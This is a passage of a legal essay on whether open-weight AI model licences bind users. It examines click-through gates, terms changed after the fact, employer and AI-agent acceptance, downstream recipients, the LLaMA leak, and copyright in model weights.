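A short promise on the form may be more likely to bind users than a long licence behind a link. In Hugging Face's sample message, users agree not to run experiments that harm human subjects. They see the whole obligation just before a button that begins with "Agree". This promise would probably become part of the contract even if the licence did not.

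Other variations are weaker:

- If the link to the terms does not work, there may be no contract. The clothing company Lands' End lost on this point in 2025, when the Ninth Circuit accepted a finding that its link was broken. Developers who move a licence to a new address without updating the gate run the same risk.
- Where one request opens a whole group of models, "including future ones", the user cannot have had notice of terms that nobody had yet written.
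- In Amazon's catalogue, changing the `accept_eula` setting to True is a clear act of acceptance, because the name of the setting gives its meaning. Notice is harder to prove. A programmer who copied the line from a tutorial may never have come across the licence, though a court could answer that anyone who types "accept" should ask what they are accepting.

Manual approval also changes when the contract forms. When approval is automatic, the developer offers the model and Ana accepts by clicking. When the developer reviews each request, her click is better understood as an offer to be bound, which the developer accepts by granting her access. A rejected applicant therefore owes nothing under the licence, even if he clicked to accept its terms.

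A developer must then prove what the user saw and clicked, perhaps years later. Hugging Face's report of access requests does not record the wording on the form. In the Rocket Mortgage case, the website's records of each button press helped to establish the contract. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake* (2026) reports that four people suing xAI over sexualised images object that the company produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and did not specify which user saw which. The wording on the screen can also decide the case. In Hoover v. Cleo AI (2026), as Proskauer recounts, a 2019 screen with a "Continue" button bound none of the users of a financial app, but a later screen bound the two who had clicked "I agree" on it. A developer that edits its gate therefore needs to keep a dated copy of every version.

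### Terms the developer can change

A user can clearly accept a document without being bound by all of it. Kaitlyn Trimble paid rent for her Maryland flat through an online portal run by the software company Entrata, which charged her about $7 each time. To pay, she had to tick a box confirming that she had read and accepted the terms. When she sued over the fees, Entrata asked the court to send her to arbitration. Two of the three Fourth Circuit judges refused in *Trimble v. Entrata, Inc* (2026).

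The majority relied on the doctrine of illusory promises. Under Maryland law, an agreement to arbitrate needs its own consideration, meaning something of value from each side, and the company typically provides this by promising to arbitrate too. Entrata's terms stated that the agreement "may change from time to time" and that users were bound by whatever version was in force when they visited. Entrata did not have to warn anyone of a change. The majority concluded that Entrata could drop its own promise to arbitrate at any time, so the promise was illusory and could not serve as consideration. Trimble also could not read a new version without visiting the portal and thereby accepting it.

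Judge Allison Rushing dissented. She read the clause to mean that the version in force on the day of a visit governs that visit, so Entrata could change the terms only for future visits. Even on the majority's reading, she argued, no change could take effect until the customer chose to return. She also noted that a federal court in Arizona had already upheld the same Entrata terms under Utah law. The doctrine may also not apply outside Maryland. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Finds Unilateral Change in Terms Provision Rendered the Arbitration Agreement* (2025) reports that the Fourth Circuit, in an earlier case on a credit card agreement, stressed that other states could adopt or reject Maryland's approach.

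The ruling threatens a safety term less than it threatens an arbitration clause in the same document. When Ana downloads the weights, the developer has already given her something valuable, and it cannot take the file back from her disk. The weights are consideration for her promise not to misuse the model, even if the developer keeps the right to rewrite other parts of the licence. Goldman takes a harsher view and calls a clause that allows changes without actual notice "a toxic provision for the entire TOS" (terms of service). The majority wrote of a company escaping all its obligations at will, but it decided only that the arbitration agreement was invalid.

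For model licences the harder problem is whether a new rule can bind someone who already has the file. The licences deal with change in different ways:

- The RAIL licences keep a fixed list of forbidden uses. Some of them, including the one for early versions of Stable Diffusion, instead let the developer update the model and ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.
- Meta can revise the use policy for its Llama models online, but the policy does not set out how users will learn of a change.
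- NVIDIA's older Open Model License lets the company update the agreement to comply with legal and regulatory requirements. The user must then either follow the new text or stop using the model.
- Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence contain no clause allowing the licensor to alter the terms of a copy it has already released.

NVIDIA's clause limits the reasons for a change, which helps against the objection that the company can do as it pleases. But it does not require notice, and Ana has no reason to revisit the licence page after the download. With Meta's policy, a court might hold that the licence adopted the list as it stood on the day Ana clicked. Courts often treat outside documents this way unless the contract clearly provides for later versions. In that case, she would not be bound by Meta's later additions to the list.

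Online services have an advantage in updating their terms because their users keep returning. xAI argues that the X users suing it each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of new terms and then kept using their accounts. Even so, Goldman told KQED that courts are "inconsistent" about updated terms. One of the plaintiffs joined in 2009, when the terms had no clause about future revisions. A person running downloaded weights on her own machine sees no such notice and may never connect to the developer again. The practical option for the developer is to attach new rules to the next model and ask users to click again.

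### Britain and the European Union

English courts reach much the same result but pay less attention to the colour of links. In Parker-Grennan v Camelot (2024), a woman playing an online lottery game believed she had won £1 million because the screen showed a matching pair of numbers. Camelot, which ran the lottery, said that a fault in the animation had displayed them and that she had won £10. The Court of Appeal held that Camelot's terms were part of the contract. Customers who click to accept terms are bound if the company took reasonable steps to make the text available beforehand, and a link can be enough. The company does not have to make them scroll through the text. Only onerous or unusual terms need more prominent notice.

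Most bans on harmful use clearly would not count as unusual terms, especially where they repeat the criminal law. NVIDIA's clause that ends a licence automatically and without warning for weakening a guardrail is more likely to count as one. Statutes also protect individual consumers against unfair terms, even after they click to accept.

The leading decision of the EU's Court of Justice is narrower. In El Majdoub (C-322/14, 2015), a car dealer bought a vehicle on a website after ticking a box to accept the seller's terms, which opened in a separate window through a link. The terms required disputes to go to a court in Belgium. The court held that this met the EU's formal requirements for such a clause because the buyer could save and print the text before the sale, whether or not he did so. The decision covers only the form of a jurisdiction clause between businesses, and national law still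 governs most other questions of agreement. The court was stricter about consumers three years earlier, when it held that a link alone did not deliver information that a seller was obliged to give them. Businesses that download through a form showing the full licence in a panel would have little basis for objecting under either approach.

### Ana or her employer

If Ana clicks for a hobby, she is the other party to the contract. If she clicks at work, she may be making a contract for her company, and that depends on the law of agency. An employee can bind an employer in three ways:

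- By actual authority, when the employer has told her to do such things or her job plainly includes them.
- By apparent authority, when the employer's own conduct leads the other side to believe reasonably that she has permission.
- By ratification, when the employer learns of the agreement afterwards and adopts it, for instance by knowingly keeping the benefit.

NVIDIA's licence treats the company as the party and Ana as its representative, but a licence cannot by itself give her the authority to act for the company. Apparent authority has to come from something the company did. A work email address may slightly strengthen the developer's case, although many people with such addresses have no power to sign anything. If Ana claims an authority she lacks, she may be personally liable to the developer.

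The developer has a stronger case against a company that follows Hugging Face's advice and runs its systems on one employee's token. The company has probably given her actual authority to accept the terms. The record shows only her name, but the company chose that arrangement and uses the model. If she had that authority, Ben's work with the file is the company's use under its contract, even though he personally promised nothing.

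It is harder to show that the firm is bound when an engineer tries out a model on her own initiative. Many firms let only their lawyers or purchasing staff accept software licences, and a developer dealing with an anonymous web form has seen nothing from the firm to suggest that the engineer can accept one. The developer might have to wait until the firm puts the model into a product, with its managers aware of the licence, and then argue that the firm ratified the contract. Until then, the developer may have a contract only with the engineer, who is unlikely to be able to pay for much harm.

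### A script with her token

A script that fetches the weights with Ana's token relies on the access she already has, so it needs no new agreement. But it is hard to prove who started the script, because the hub's records will show Ana's account even if it was Ben or a former colleague who kept a copy of the token. The law firm FBT Gibbons, writing about purchases by AI agents, warns that evidence that a credentialed device acted does not prove that its owner intended the particular transaction.

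A script can also accept terms, for example by setting `accept_eula` to True. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every U.S. state except New York has adopted in some version, provides for this. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without a person reviewing it. Two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the resulting terms. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent by doing something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the transaction.

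The first rule covers two scripts dealing with each other. The second covers the ordinary gate, where nobody at the developer sees Ana's click before the software lets her in. The Act also attributes an electronic act to a person if it was that person's act, and allows any kind of evidence to prove it, including the security procedure in use. If Ana's company runs a program every night that contains the acceptance line, it will struggle to argue that nobody agreed.

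### An AI agent that clicks

By late 2026 an engineer can ask an AI agent to find a suitable image model and set it up. An agent with access to a browser and her account could open the model's access page, fill in the form and tick the box accepting the terms while she does something else. The agent is not a party to the contract, because software has no legal personality, so the question is whether its click binds the engineer or her company.

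The 1999 Act suggests that it does. An agent of this kind fits the definition, and the Act's official commentary treats such programs as tools whose users are generally responsible for the results. But the Act was written for programs with fixed responses, and it leaves the content of the contract to other law. FBT Gibbons asks what the user agreed to, through which action and when, and how much she left for the software to choose. If Ana told the agent to accept the Llama licence and download the model, the click carries out her decision. If she asked for "something that edits photos", the agent chose both the model and the legal duties that came with it.

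The two-step test also fits poorly, because courts ask whether a reasonably prudent person would have noticed the terms, and Ana never saw the page. The agent may have processed all the text on it, including the grey print. A developer would argue that someone who sends software to make agreements cannot complain that she was absent. FBT Gibbons thinks users in this position have a stronger argument than usual that the process was unfair, because they had no realistic chance to read the terms. It does not expect courts to throw out standard terms wholesale on that ground. It advises companies to decide in advance which event counts as assent and to keep a log that separates the user's instruction from the agent's choices.

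European law puts more weight on the scope of the user's permission. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that the user is bound if the agent acts within the authority she gave it. If the agent exceeds that authority, she is generally not bound unless the circumstances made it reasonable for the other side to rely on the agent. Under that approach, a vague request for a photo editor might not authorise the agent to accept a licence with unusual duties.

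The most prominent American ruling on whether an AI agent's actions count as its user's or its developer's concerned hacking law, not contracts. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant in its Comet browser that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. A trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity, which returned instructions, and only the customer's computer communicated with Amazon. The court therefore found that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

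The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This fits the 1999 Act, and a developer could cite it to argue that an agent's click on a gate counts as the click of the user who sent it. But the decision covers only who gains access to a computer under two anti-hacking laws. It came at a preliminary stage, on one set of facts, and the judges noted that the result might differ for agents that have more autonomy or contact a website's servers directly. They left contract claims open. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) reports a footnote stating that Amazon can still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". The court did not decide how a user agrees to such terms when an agent clicks, so a developer suing Ana over her agent's click would still have to prove that she had authorised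 it to accept the licence.

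## Are people who get the model from someone else bound?

Chloe downloaded a compressed image model from a stranger's page that showed no licence, and neither she nor any software acting for her clicked to accept terms. Under the rule of privity, Ana's promises to the developer do not bind Chloe. English law has long had the same rule, and the French Civil Code contains it too. Ben is in the same position as Chloe unless Ana had authority to bind the company.

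To hold Chloe to the terms, a developer needs either a second agreement that she did enter or a legal theory that does not depend on her agreement. Most of these options fail on the facts of her download, though some would succeed if those facts were slightly different.

### When the firm passes the terms on

Suppose Ana's employer fine-tunes the model and publishes the result on its own gated page. It follows the pass-through clause by displaying the developer's licence and copying the list of forbidden uses into its own terms. If Chloe gets the model there and ticks the box, she has made a contract, under the same test of notice and assent that applied to Ana.

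Her promise, however, is to the firm. A maker of photo-editing software has little reason to sue a hobbyist over a fake image, while the developer may have a reason but has no contract with her. American law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract as a third-party beneficiary. In Goonewardene v. ADP (2019), the California Supreme Court required three things: the outsider would in fact benefit, a motivating purpose of the parties was to provide that benefit, and a suit by the outsider would fit the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. A developer could argue that the firm included the ban only because the developer's licence required it. Whether Chloe shared that purpose is less clear. The firm could remove most of the doubt by stating in its terms that the developer may enforce them. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 gives effect to such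 a statement.

Some licences avoid the problem by making the original owner a party to every new agreement. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux operating system's core, each new recipient automatically receives a licence from the original licensor, not from the person who handed over the copy. Meta seems to intend something similar for Llama. Its licence exempts people who receive the model inside a finished product from one section of commercial terms. That exemption makes sense only if Meta thinks the other sections apply to them.

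The clause also has to be followed each time the model is passed on. If one of the firm's customers uploads the model again without the terms, that customer has broken a promise, but everyone who downloads the new copy is in Chloe's original position. NVIDIA's older licence is more vulnerable to this problem than the RAIL texts, because it requires users only to pass on a copy of the licence. Whether the next user is bound then depends on whether receiving a document can create a contract.

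### A licence file that comes with the weights

Many copies on the hub do keep the licence as a text file beside the weights. Meta's and NVIDIA's licences treat use as agreement, so a recipient who reads the file and keeps using the model is in a position somewhat like that of Verio, which kept collecting domain-name data after it knew the conditions attached to it.

Notice is the easier part of the argument, though it is far from certain. A LICENSE file in a folder with a dozen others is less conspicuous than a line beside a button, and many programs that run models at home download only the compressed model file. The usual format for such files, GGUF, has a field for the licence's name, so a user may see "llama3.1" scroll past at start-up without seeing any terms. If Chloe admitted reading the licence, a court would not need to consider how visible it was.

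The harder part is consideration. Ana got the file from the developer in return for her promise, but Chloe got hers from a stranger, so the developer can offer her only permission to use it. If copyright does not cover the weights, she is already free to use them, and a promise given in exchange for permission she doesn't need is not normally a contract. The developer could reply that giving up even a doubtful legal claim counts as consideration if the claim is honestly held. That argument works best when two sides have settled a real dispute, and it is hard to apply to someone who opened a text file.

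### Restrictions that run with a thing

Under land law, a homeowner who promises the neighbours never to build above two storeys can, with the right paperwork, bind everyone who later buys the house. Lawyers call such restrictions servitudes. If a servitude could attach to a file of model weights, it would matter much less that Chloe didn't know about the contract.

For more than a century, courts have been reluctant to enforce restrictions on ordinary goods against later owners who never agreed to them. In Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus (1908), a publisher printed a notice in a novel forbidding dealers to sell it for less than a dollar. The owners of Macy's, who knew about the notice but had not agreed to it, sold the novel for 89 cents, and the US Supreme Court ruled in their favor. An English court had reached the same result in Taddy v. Sterious (1904), over a minimum price printed on packets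 of tobacco. In Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), Lexmark had sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised not to reuse them. The Supreme Court ruled that Lexmark might have had a contract claim against those customers, but could not use its patents against a company that bought the empty cartridges and refilled them.

In "The New Servitudes" (2008), law professor Molly Shaffer Van Houweling examined software licences written to apply to each copy, whoever holds it. She tested them against the traditional objections to servitudes. Later owners may not know about a restriction, or may find it hard to discover. A restriction can outlast the circumstances that justified it, leaving current users under the control of someone no longer involved. It can also harm people who had no part in the deal.

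The objection about notice applies fully to Chloe. The objection about time also has some force, since a list of forbidden uses written in 2022 may be a poor fit for later uses. But concern about harm to outsiders supports many safety terms, such as a ban on sexual images of real people, which exists to protect outsiders. A court that wanted to make an exception for such a term could start from that protective purpose.

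Henderson and Lemley, citing Van Houweling's article, write that courts disfavour covenants controlling the later use of things one doesn't own. They accept that courts have occasionally approved "covenants running with the software", where the terms were attached to a specific thing and travelled with it. They see nothing like that in AI, but they are discussing model outputs, such as text from ChatGPT, which comes with no terms attached. Weights are different because a licence can be stored in the same folder and passed on with them.

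Henderson and Lemley say little about open-weight licences beyond observing that they leave users free to share the model, generally on condition that users make their own product open on similar terms. This describes the GPL better than the Llama and RAIL licences, whose pass-through clauses are at least meant to bind Chloe. The mismatch weakens their conclusion less than it might seem, because the conclusion rests on copyright. They argue that without copyright there is probably no property, intellectual or physical, for a covenant to attach to. A download is an even weaker case for a covenant than the tobacco packet, because the tobacco company once owned the packet, whereas Chloe's copy was created on her own disk.

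In Vernor v. Autodesk (2010), a software company succeeded against a man who had never agreed to its licence. He was selling second-hand copies of the design program AutoCAD on eBay, and Autodesk's licence forbade transfers. The Ninth Circuit held that he could not rely on the rule that lets owners resell their copies, because the firm he bought from had been only a licensee, not an owner. Autodesk's claim against him depended on its owning the copyright in AutoCAD.

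### Blaming someone for the breach

Even if Chloe owes no duty under the contract, she might still be liable for interfering with it. Most American states impose liability for intentionally causing a breach of someone else's contract, which requires that the defendant knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it. Chloe didn't know about the contract, and someone else had removed the terms before she got involved. The claim would be much stronger against somebody who tells Ana, "I can't get past the gate, send me your copy and leave out the licence".

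Even that claim has to survive preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state claims equivalent to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley note that courts have already dismissed claims of interference with economic advantage in generative AI cases. Preemption can also defeat a claim over material that copyright deliberately leaves unprotected, so a developer may lose the tort claim even if it has no copyright to sue on. The Second Circuit took a strict line in Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1983), holding that requiring knowledge and intent did not make an interference claim different from a copyright claim. A developer would do better to allege that the stranger induced Ana to make forbidden images than that he induced her to hand over a copy.

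Ana is the most straightforward defendant. If she put the weights on a public page without the terms, she broke the pass-through clause, whatever her reasons. Leaving the file on the company's shared storage is less clearly a breach, because if the company is the licensee, it has not distributed anything when Ben opens its folder. Henderson and Lemley agree that a developer may have a claim against the first user, depending on the wording of the term and what the user knew, but they call the claim "cold comfort" where that user is an individual or a small business.

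A developer must also identify Ana as the source of the copy. Everyone who passes the gate normally receives the same file, so the weights in a stray copy do not show whose download it came from. Even if the developer won a suit against Ana, an order for her to pay or to stop doing something would not put a duty on Chloe or anyone else.

### The television buyer's case

Contract law sometimes lets people claim a benefit under an agreement they did not make, but it very rarely imposes a duty on them. A lawsuit in California is testing how far outsiders can claim benefits under software licences.

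In 2018 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software, bought a Vizio television that ran on Linux and other programs under the GPL. This licence requires anyone who distributes the software in a product to make available its source code, the human-readable text that programmers can change. The Conservancy found no code with the television and complained. According to its complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, Vizio then supplied six supposedly complete versions, none of which could be fully turned back into a working program. The Conservancy sued in October 2021.

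The Conservancy sued as a customer, not as an author of the software. Vizio replied that only copyright holders can enforce the GPL, and the Conservancy's president had once written much the same. In 2022 a federal judge, Josephine Staton, sent the case back to state court. She reasoned that copyright law gives nobody a right to receive source code, so a claim to it rested on a separate contractual promise. In December 2023 the state judge, Sandy Leal, also held that copyright law did not displace the claim and refused to decide the case for Vizio without a trial, as reported in DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). She found no wording in the licences that excluded outsiders and no evidence on the point from the Free Software Foundation, which wrote them.

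The Conservancy's second theory does not require a beneficiary. A menu on the television offered the source code on request, and the Conservancy argues that its systems administrator accepted the offer by asking for the code. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* describes a provisional ruling that this request created a direct contract. The judge also tentatively rejected the beneficiary argument, mainly on procedural grounds. In February 2026, Judge Leal instead sent both theories to trial because the parties disagreed about the intent behind the licence and about who had asked for the code and when, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026). Vizio had won a narrower point in December 2025, when the judge held that this version of the GPL does not require the company to let owners reinstall modified code and keep the television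 working.

The trial was postponed from January to 10 August 2026, and the Conservancy expected a ruling three to six months after it ended. On 13 November, *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* (Rijo, 2026) still described the dispute as a current lawsuit. According to PPC Land, US courts had not previously decided whether consumers can enforce the GPL as beneficiaries.

A win for the Conservancy would not give Chloe any duties, because it would let recipients enforce a licence against others, not let a licensor enforce one against recipients. It could matter more to the people whom safety terms protect. If Ana made a sexual image with a woman's face in it, the woman could argue that Ana's promise to the developer was for her benefit and sue to enforce it. She would have to show that protecting people like her was a motivating purpose of the licence, and that the developer was not merely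 guarding its reputation. A developer can block such claims by adding a sentence to the licence that denies rights to third parties.

A recipient who relies on the licence's permissions has to accept its restrictions too. If the developer sued Chloe for copyright infringement and she cited the permission in the Llama licence as her defence, she could hardly reject the use policy that comes with it. But she would need the licence only if the developer had a copyright to enforce.

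### How often the terms survive copying

Later recipients can't agree to the terms, or even know of them, unless they receive them. Two audits by a team at Queen's University in Canada indicate how often they do. One, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected the records of 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on the hub up to April 2025. Of the roughly 605,000 models sorted by licence, 19 per cent had licences written for machine learning, which often restrict use.

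The team then looked for software that used the popular models. It took 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for Python files that named them. To exclude files that only mentioned a model, it analysed each file's structure and looked for any of about 11,000 known ways of running a model. This left about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. The team then used a scanning program to identify the licences in each project.

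| Type of licence on the model | Share of links where the project kept that type |
|---|---|
| Permissive (such as MIT or Apache 2.0) | 91.9% |
| Copyleft (such as the GPL) | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| Machine-learning licence | 0.4% |

Under the team's rules, 35.5 per cent of the 362,424 links between a model and a project had a licence conflict. In 85 per cent of the conflicts, a project under a permissive licence was using a model under a machine-learning licence. The team's software could suggest a licence that met the model's terms for 86.4 per cent of these conflicts, so most were avoidable. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that developers treat a model like any other software library and pick a familiar licence out of habit.

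A project of this kind usually contains code that calls a model by its name on Hugging Face, not the weights themselves, so the table does not show that safety terms vanish from 99.6 per cent of copies. Anyone who runs the code downloads the model from Hugging Face, and if the model is gated they need their own access. The project's MIT licence may be accurate for its own code. The problem is lack of notice, because someone who reads only that licence will not learn that the model the project uses comes with a list of forbidden uses.

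The conflict rate also depends heavily on the rules used to identify conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues concluded that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the model's original terms, even if its own code has another licence, and they counted violations on that basis. Under two older sets of rules, which the team considers unsuited to AI licences, only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of the same kind of links had conflicts. Meta's requirement to pass on the agreement also covers products that contain Llama, and it is debatable whether a program that merely names the model contains it.

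The later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), looked for the licence documents themselves. It traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a training dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. In 28,724 of them, all three parts were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). All three licences require people who pass the work on to keep the licence text and the copyright notice.

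Only 4.2 per cent of the 4,077 models in those chains included the full licence text, and 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the applications, 74.2 per cent had both. The 15 most followed organisations on the hub did no better than other model publishers, with 7 complete items out of 462. Applications built on the few models with complete documents kept the copyright notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75 per cent. The test required the notice's exact wording, apart from punctuation and capitals, so an application that credited the model in its own words counted as a failure.

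None of these three licences contains a safety term, so the audit is indirect evidence about the promises Ana made, but the team's explanation for the missing documents applies to those promises too. Hugging Face displays a licence mainly as a label on the model's page, whereas GitHub users expect a separate licence file. A visitor can learn from the label that a model is under a RAIL licence without seeing any of the forbidden uses. But developers who write their own terms probably take more care with them than those who pick MIT from a menu. Meta, for example, supplies its licence and use policy along with the Llama weights. Software that detects licence conflicts, such as Duan and colleagues' ModelGo, is little help when documents are missing, because it starts from the licence each project declares.

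Both audits follow models into applications, but neither measures what happens when someone copies a model from one page of the hub to another, as the stranger did with Chloe's. Henderson and Lemley don't count these re-uploads either, so the number of people in Chloe's position is unknown.

### The LLaMA leak

In the best-known case, Meta controlled access far more strictly than a tick box does. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights only to people who applied. It considered researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories case by case, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. Applicants had to say who they were and what they worked on, which is more than Hugging Face's automatic approval requires.

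About a week later, an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to the weights as a torrent, which lets users share large files directly between their computers. Someone then suggested on Meta's GitHub page for the model that the company add the link to its instructions to save bandwidth. Within another week or so, a programmer released llama.cpp, software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to bypass its approval process but defended the process.

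Whoever first shared the file had presumably accepted Meta's terms or got it from someone who had. Meta could have sued the person who accepted the terms for breach, if it could find them. The thousands who used the torrent had neither applied for access nor agreed to any terms. A pass-through clause would not have helped, because the person who posted the file did not intend to follow any terms.

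Meta instead sent copyright takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American statute that encourages websites to remove material when a copyright owner complains. In March 2023, for example, it asked GitHub to take down a project whose script fetched the weights from another server. Such notices can work against people who never agreed to Meta's terms, but the sender must state that the material infringes a copyright. The notices could get particular pages removed, but not the copies people had already downloaded or were sharing by torrent. Meta did not take the leak to court, so no judge had to decide whether it owned a copyright in the weights.

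## Does anyone own the weights, and does it matter?

After LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown notices claiming copyright in the weights, because it had no contract with the people hosting them. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a case about boxed software, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that a copyright is "a right against the world", while contracts generally affect only the people who made them.

Ownership also affects what a developer can win. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), the Ninth Circuit listed reasons why a software company might prefer to sue for copyright infringement rather than breach of contract. Contract damages generally cover only the actual loss. A copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss, and can also seek legal fees and the seizure of infringing copies. Someone who uses a model to make a fake nude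 photograph of a woman harms her, but the developer may have no loss it can measure in money.

Even so, a copyright would not make every term of a licence binding on everyone. Courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission itself, from covenants, which are only promises.

### Conditions and covenants

Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote free software for model railways, including DecoderPro, which hobbyists could download under the open-source Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program. Jacobsen alleged that someone on Katzer's side had copied DecoderPro files into it without the authors' names, copyright notices and account of the changes that the licence required. A trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused to order Katzer to stop.

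The Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases, disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The open-source licence in that case let people copy and modify the files "provided that" they met its requirements, and in California contract law those words usually create a condition. Someone who copies without meeting a condition copies without permission, which is infringement, so such a licence can work without a signature or a click. The judges worried that these requirements would mean little unless courts could order people to follow them, because nobody could put a money value on a missing credit.

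Sun Microsystems had less success against Microsoft. Sun had licensed its Java technology to Microsoft, and the licence required Microsoft to keep its versions compatible with Sun's. The Ninth Circuit explained in 1999 that a copyright owner who grants a licence can ordinarily sue the licensee only for breach of contract, not for infringement, unless the licensee goes outside the scope of the licence. The trial judge then found that the compatibility duties were covenants rather than limits on that scope, because the licence did not make Microsoft's permission depend on them.

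Courts tend to read an ambiguous term as a covenant, meaning a promise rather than a condition, because losing a whole licence over one broken term is harsh. NVIDIA's older licence, with its rights "explicitly conditioned" on full compliance, is clearly meant to create conditions. Meta's Llama licence requires users to follow the use policy but does not expressly make the permission depend on it, so a court could well read the policy as a list of promises.

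Careful drafting is not enough, however. Blizzard forbade players of its online game World of Warcraft to use bots. A small firm, MDY, sold about 120,000 licences for Glider, a bot that played the early levels for customers. Running the game copies it into a computer's working memory, and Blizzard argued that Glider's users infringed its copyright because it had licensed that copying only to players who obeyed the rules. The trial court agreed and entered a $6.5 million judgment against MDY and its owner, which also covered other claims.

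The Ninth Circuit reversed the finding of infringement. It read the ban on bots as a covenant and stated a more general rule that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term has a "nexus", or link, to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute the work. Without that rule, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement by making its licence conditional on good behaviour. In an example they borrowed from an earlier case, a licence lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would be infringement, but reading the last ten pages would only be a breach of contract.

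### Is a forbidden image an infringement?

Assume for now that copyright protects the weights, and that Ana uses the model to make a sexual image of a colleague who has not consented. Loading the model copies the weights into her computer's memory, just as starting the game copied Blizzard's code. The developer could argue that its license did not cover forbidden uses, so this copy was unlicensed.

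Blizzard made the same argument and lost. Ana's computer makes an identical copy of the weights whether she asks for a picture of her colleague or of a landscape. The ban concerns the picture and the woman in it, and the picture is not a copy of the weights. So under the nexus rule, Ana has broken a promise but not infringed a copyright, even if the licence calls the ban a condition.

Most entries in an acceptable use policy would come out the same way, but some safety terms do concern copying, adapting or distributing:

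- **Passing on the terms.** Distribution is one of the owner's exclusive rights. If Ana posts the weights without the licence, she is in much the same position as Katzer, who allegedly left out the notices.
- **Keeping guardrails.** A user who fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing harmful requests has adapted the weights, which also requires the owner's permission. A user who gets past the refusals with a clever prompt has changed nothing in the file.
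- **Fine-tuning for a forbidden purpose.** A developer could withhold permission to adapt the model for making sexual images of real people. That would give it an infringement claim against someone who builds and publishes such a version, though not against someone who merely makes images with the original.

A developer might also try to get round the nexus rule by ending Ana's licence because of the images, then suing her for each later time she loads the model. Blizzard's terms also allowed it to end a player's licence, but the court did not have to decide whether a player who carried on would infringe. A developer that gives notice and sues only over later copying has the more conventional claim. NVIDIA's automatic termination is more doubtful because the infringement would begin with the forbidden conduct itself, which is close to what the judges refused to allow.

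Ana may have another defence, because American law lets the owner of a copy of a computer program load it into memory without permission. World of Warcraft players could not use this rule because Blizzard kept title to the software, limited its transfer and restricted its use, which made them licensees rather than owners. Open-weight licences also restrict use, but they let users pass the model on freely as long as the terms go with it, so a court might decide that Ana owns her copy. For the defence to succeed, the court would also have to accept that a file of weights is a computer program, which the argument over copyright leaves in doubt.

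### The case against copyright in weights

Training begins with a file of more or less random numbers. A program feeds the model an example, measures how far its answer is from the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the model performs well. The developer's staff choose the data, the size of the model and the training method, but nobody chooses any particular number.

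American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in 2025 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*.

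The ruling does not settle the question for weights, because the court did not consider Thaler's other argument, that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine. He had waived that argument at the Copyright Office. A developer would make the same argument about its training system.

The U.S. Copyright Office has responded to a similar argument in Jason Allen's lawsuit over a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney. In the *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers accepted that Allen had devised the prompts and picked the result he liked best, but argued that he had not controlled the picture's visual elements. They also argued that he could probably have registered it if he had disclaimed the parts he did not create. Henderson and Lemley expect the same reasoning to apply to weights. The Office has compared prompting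 to instructing a commissioned artist, and they regard choosing training data as an equally or perhaps more distant form of control.

Their other objection is that weights are in effect the procedure that turns an input into an output. Copyright does not protect a procedure, process or method of operation, whatever form it takes, and courts have repeatedly refused to protect the purely functional parts of software.

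A developer could answer that courts have protected software stored as ones and zeros since at least Apple v. Franklin (1983), even though few people can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that such files are translations of code that programmers wrote. The weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

### The best case for it

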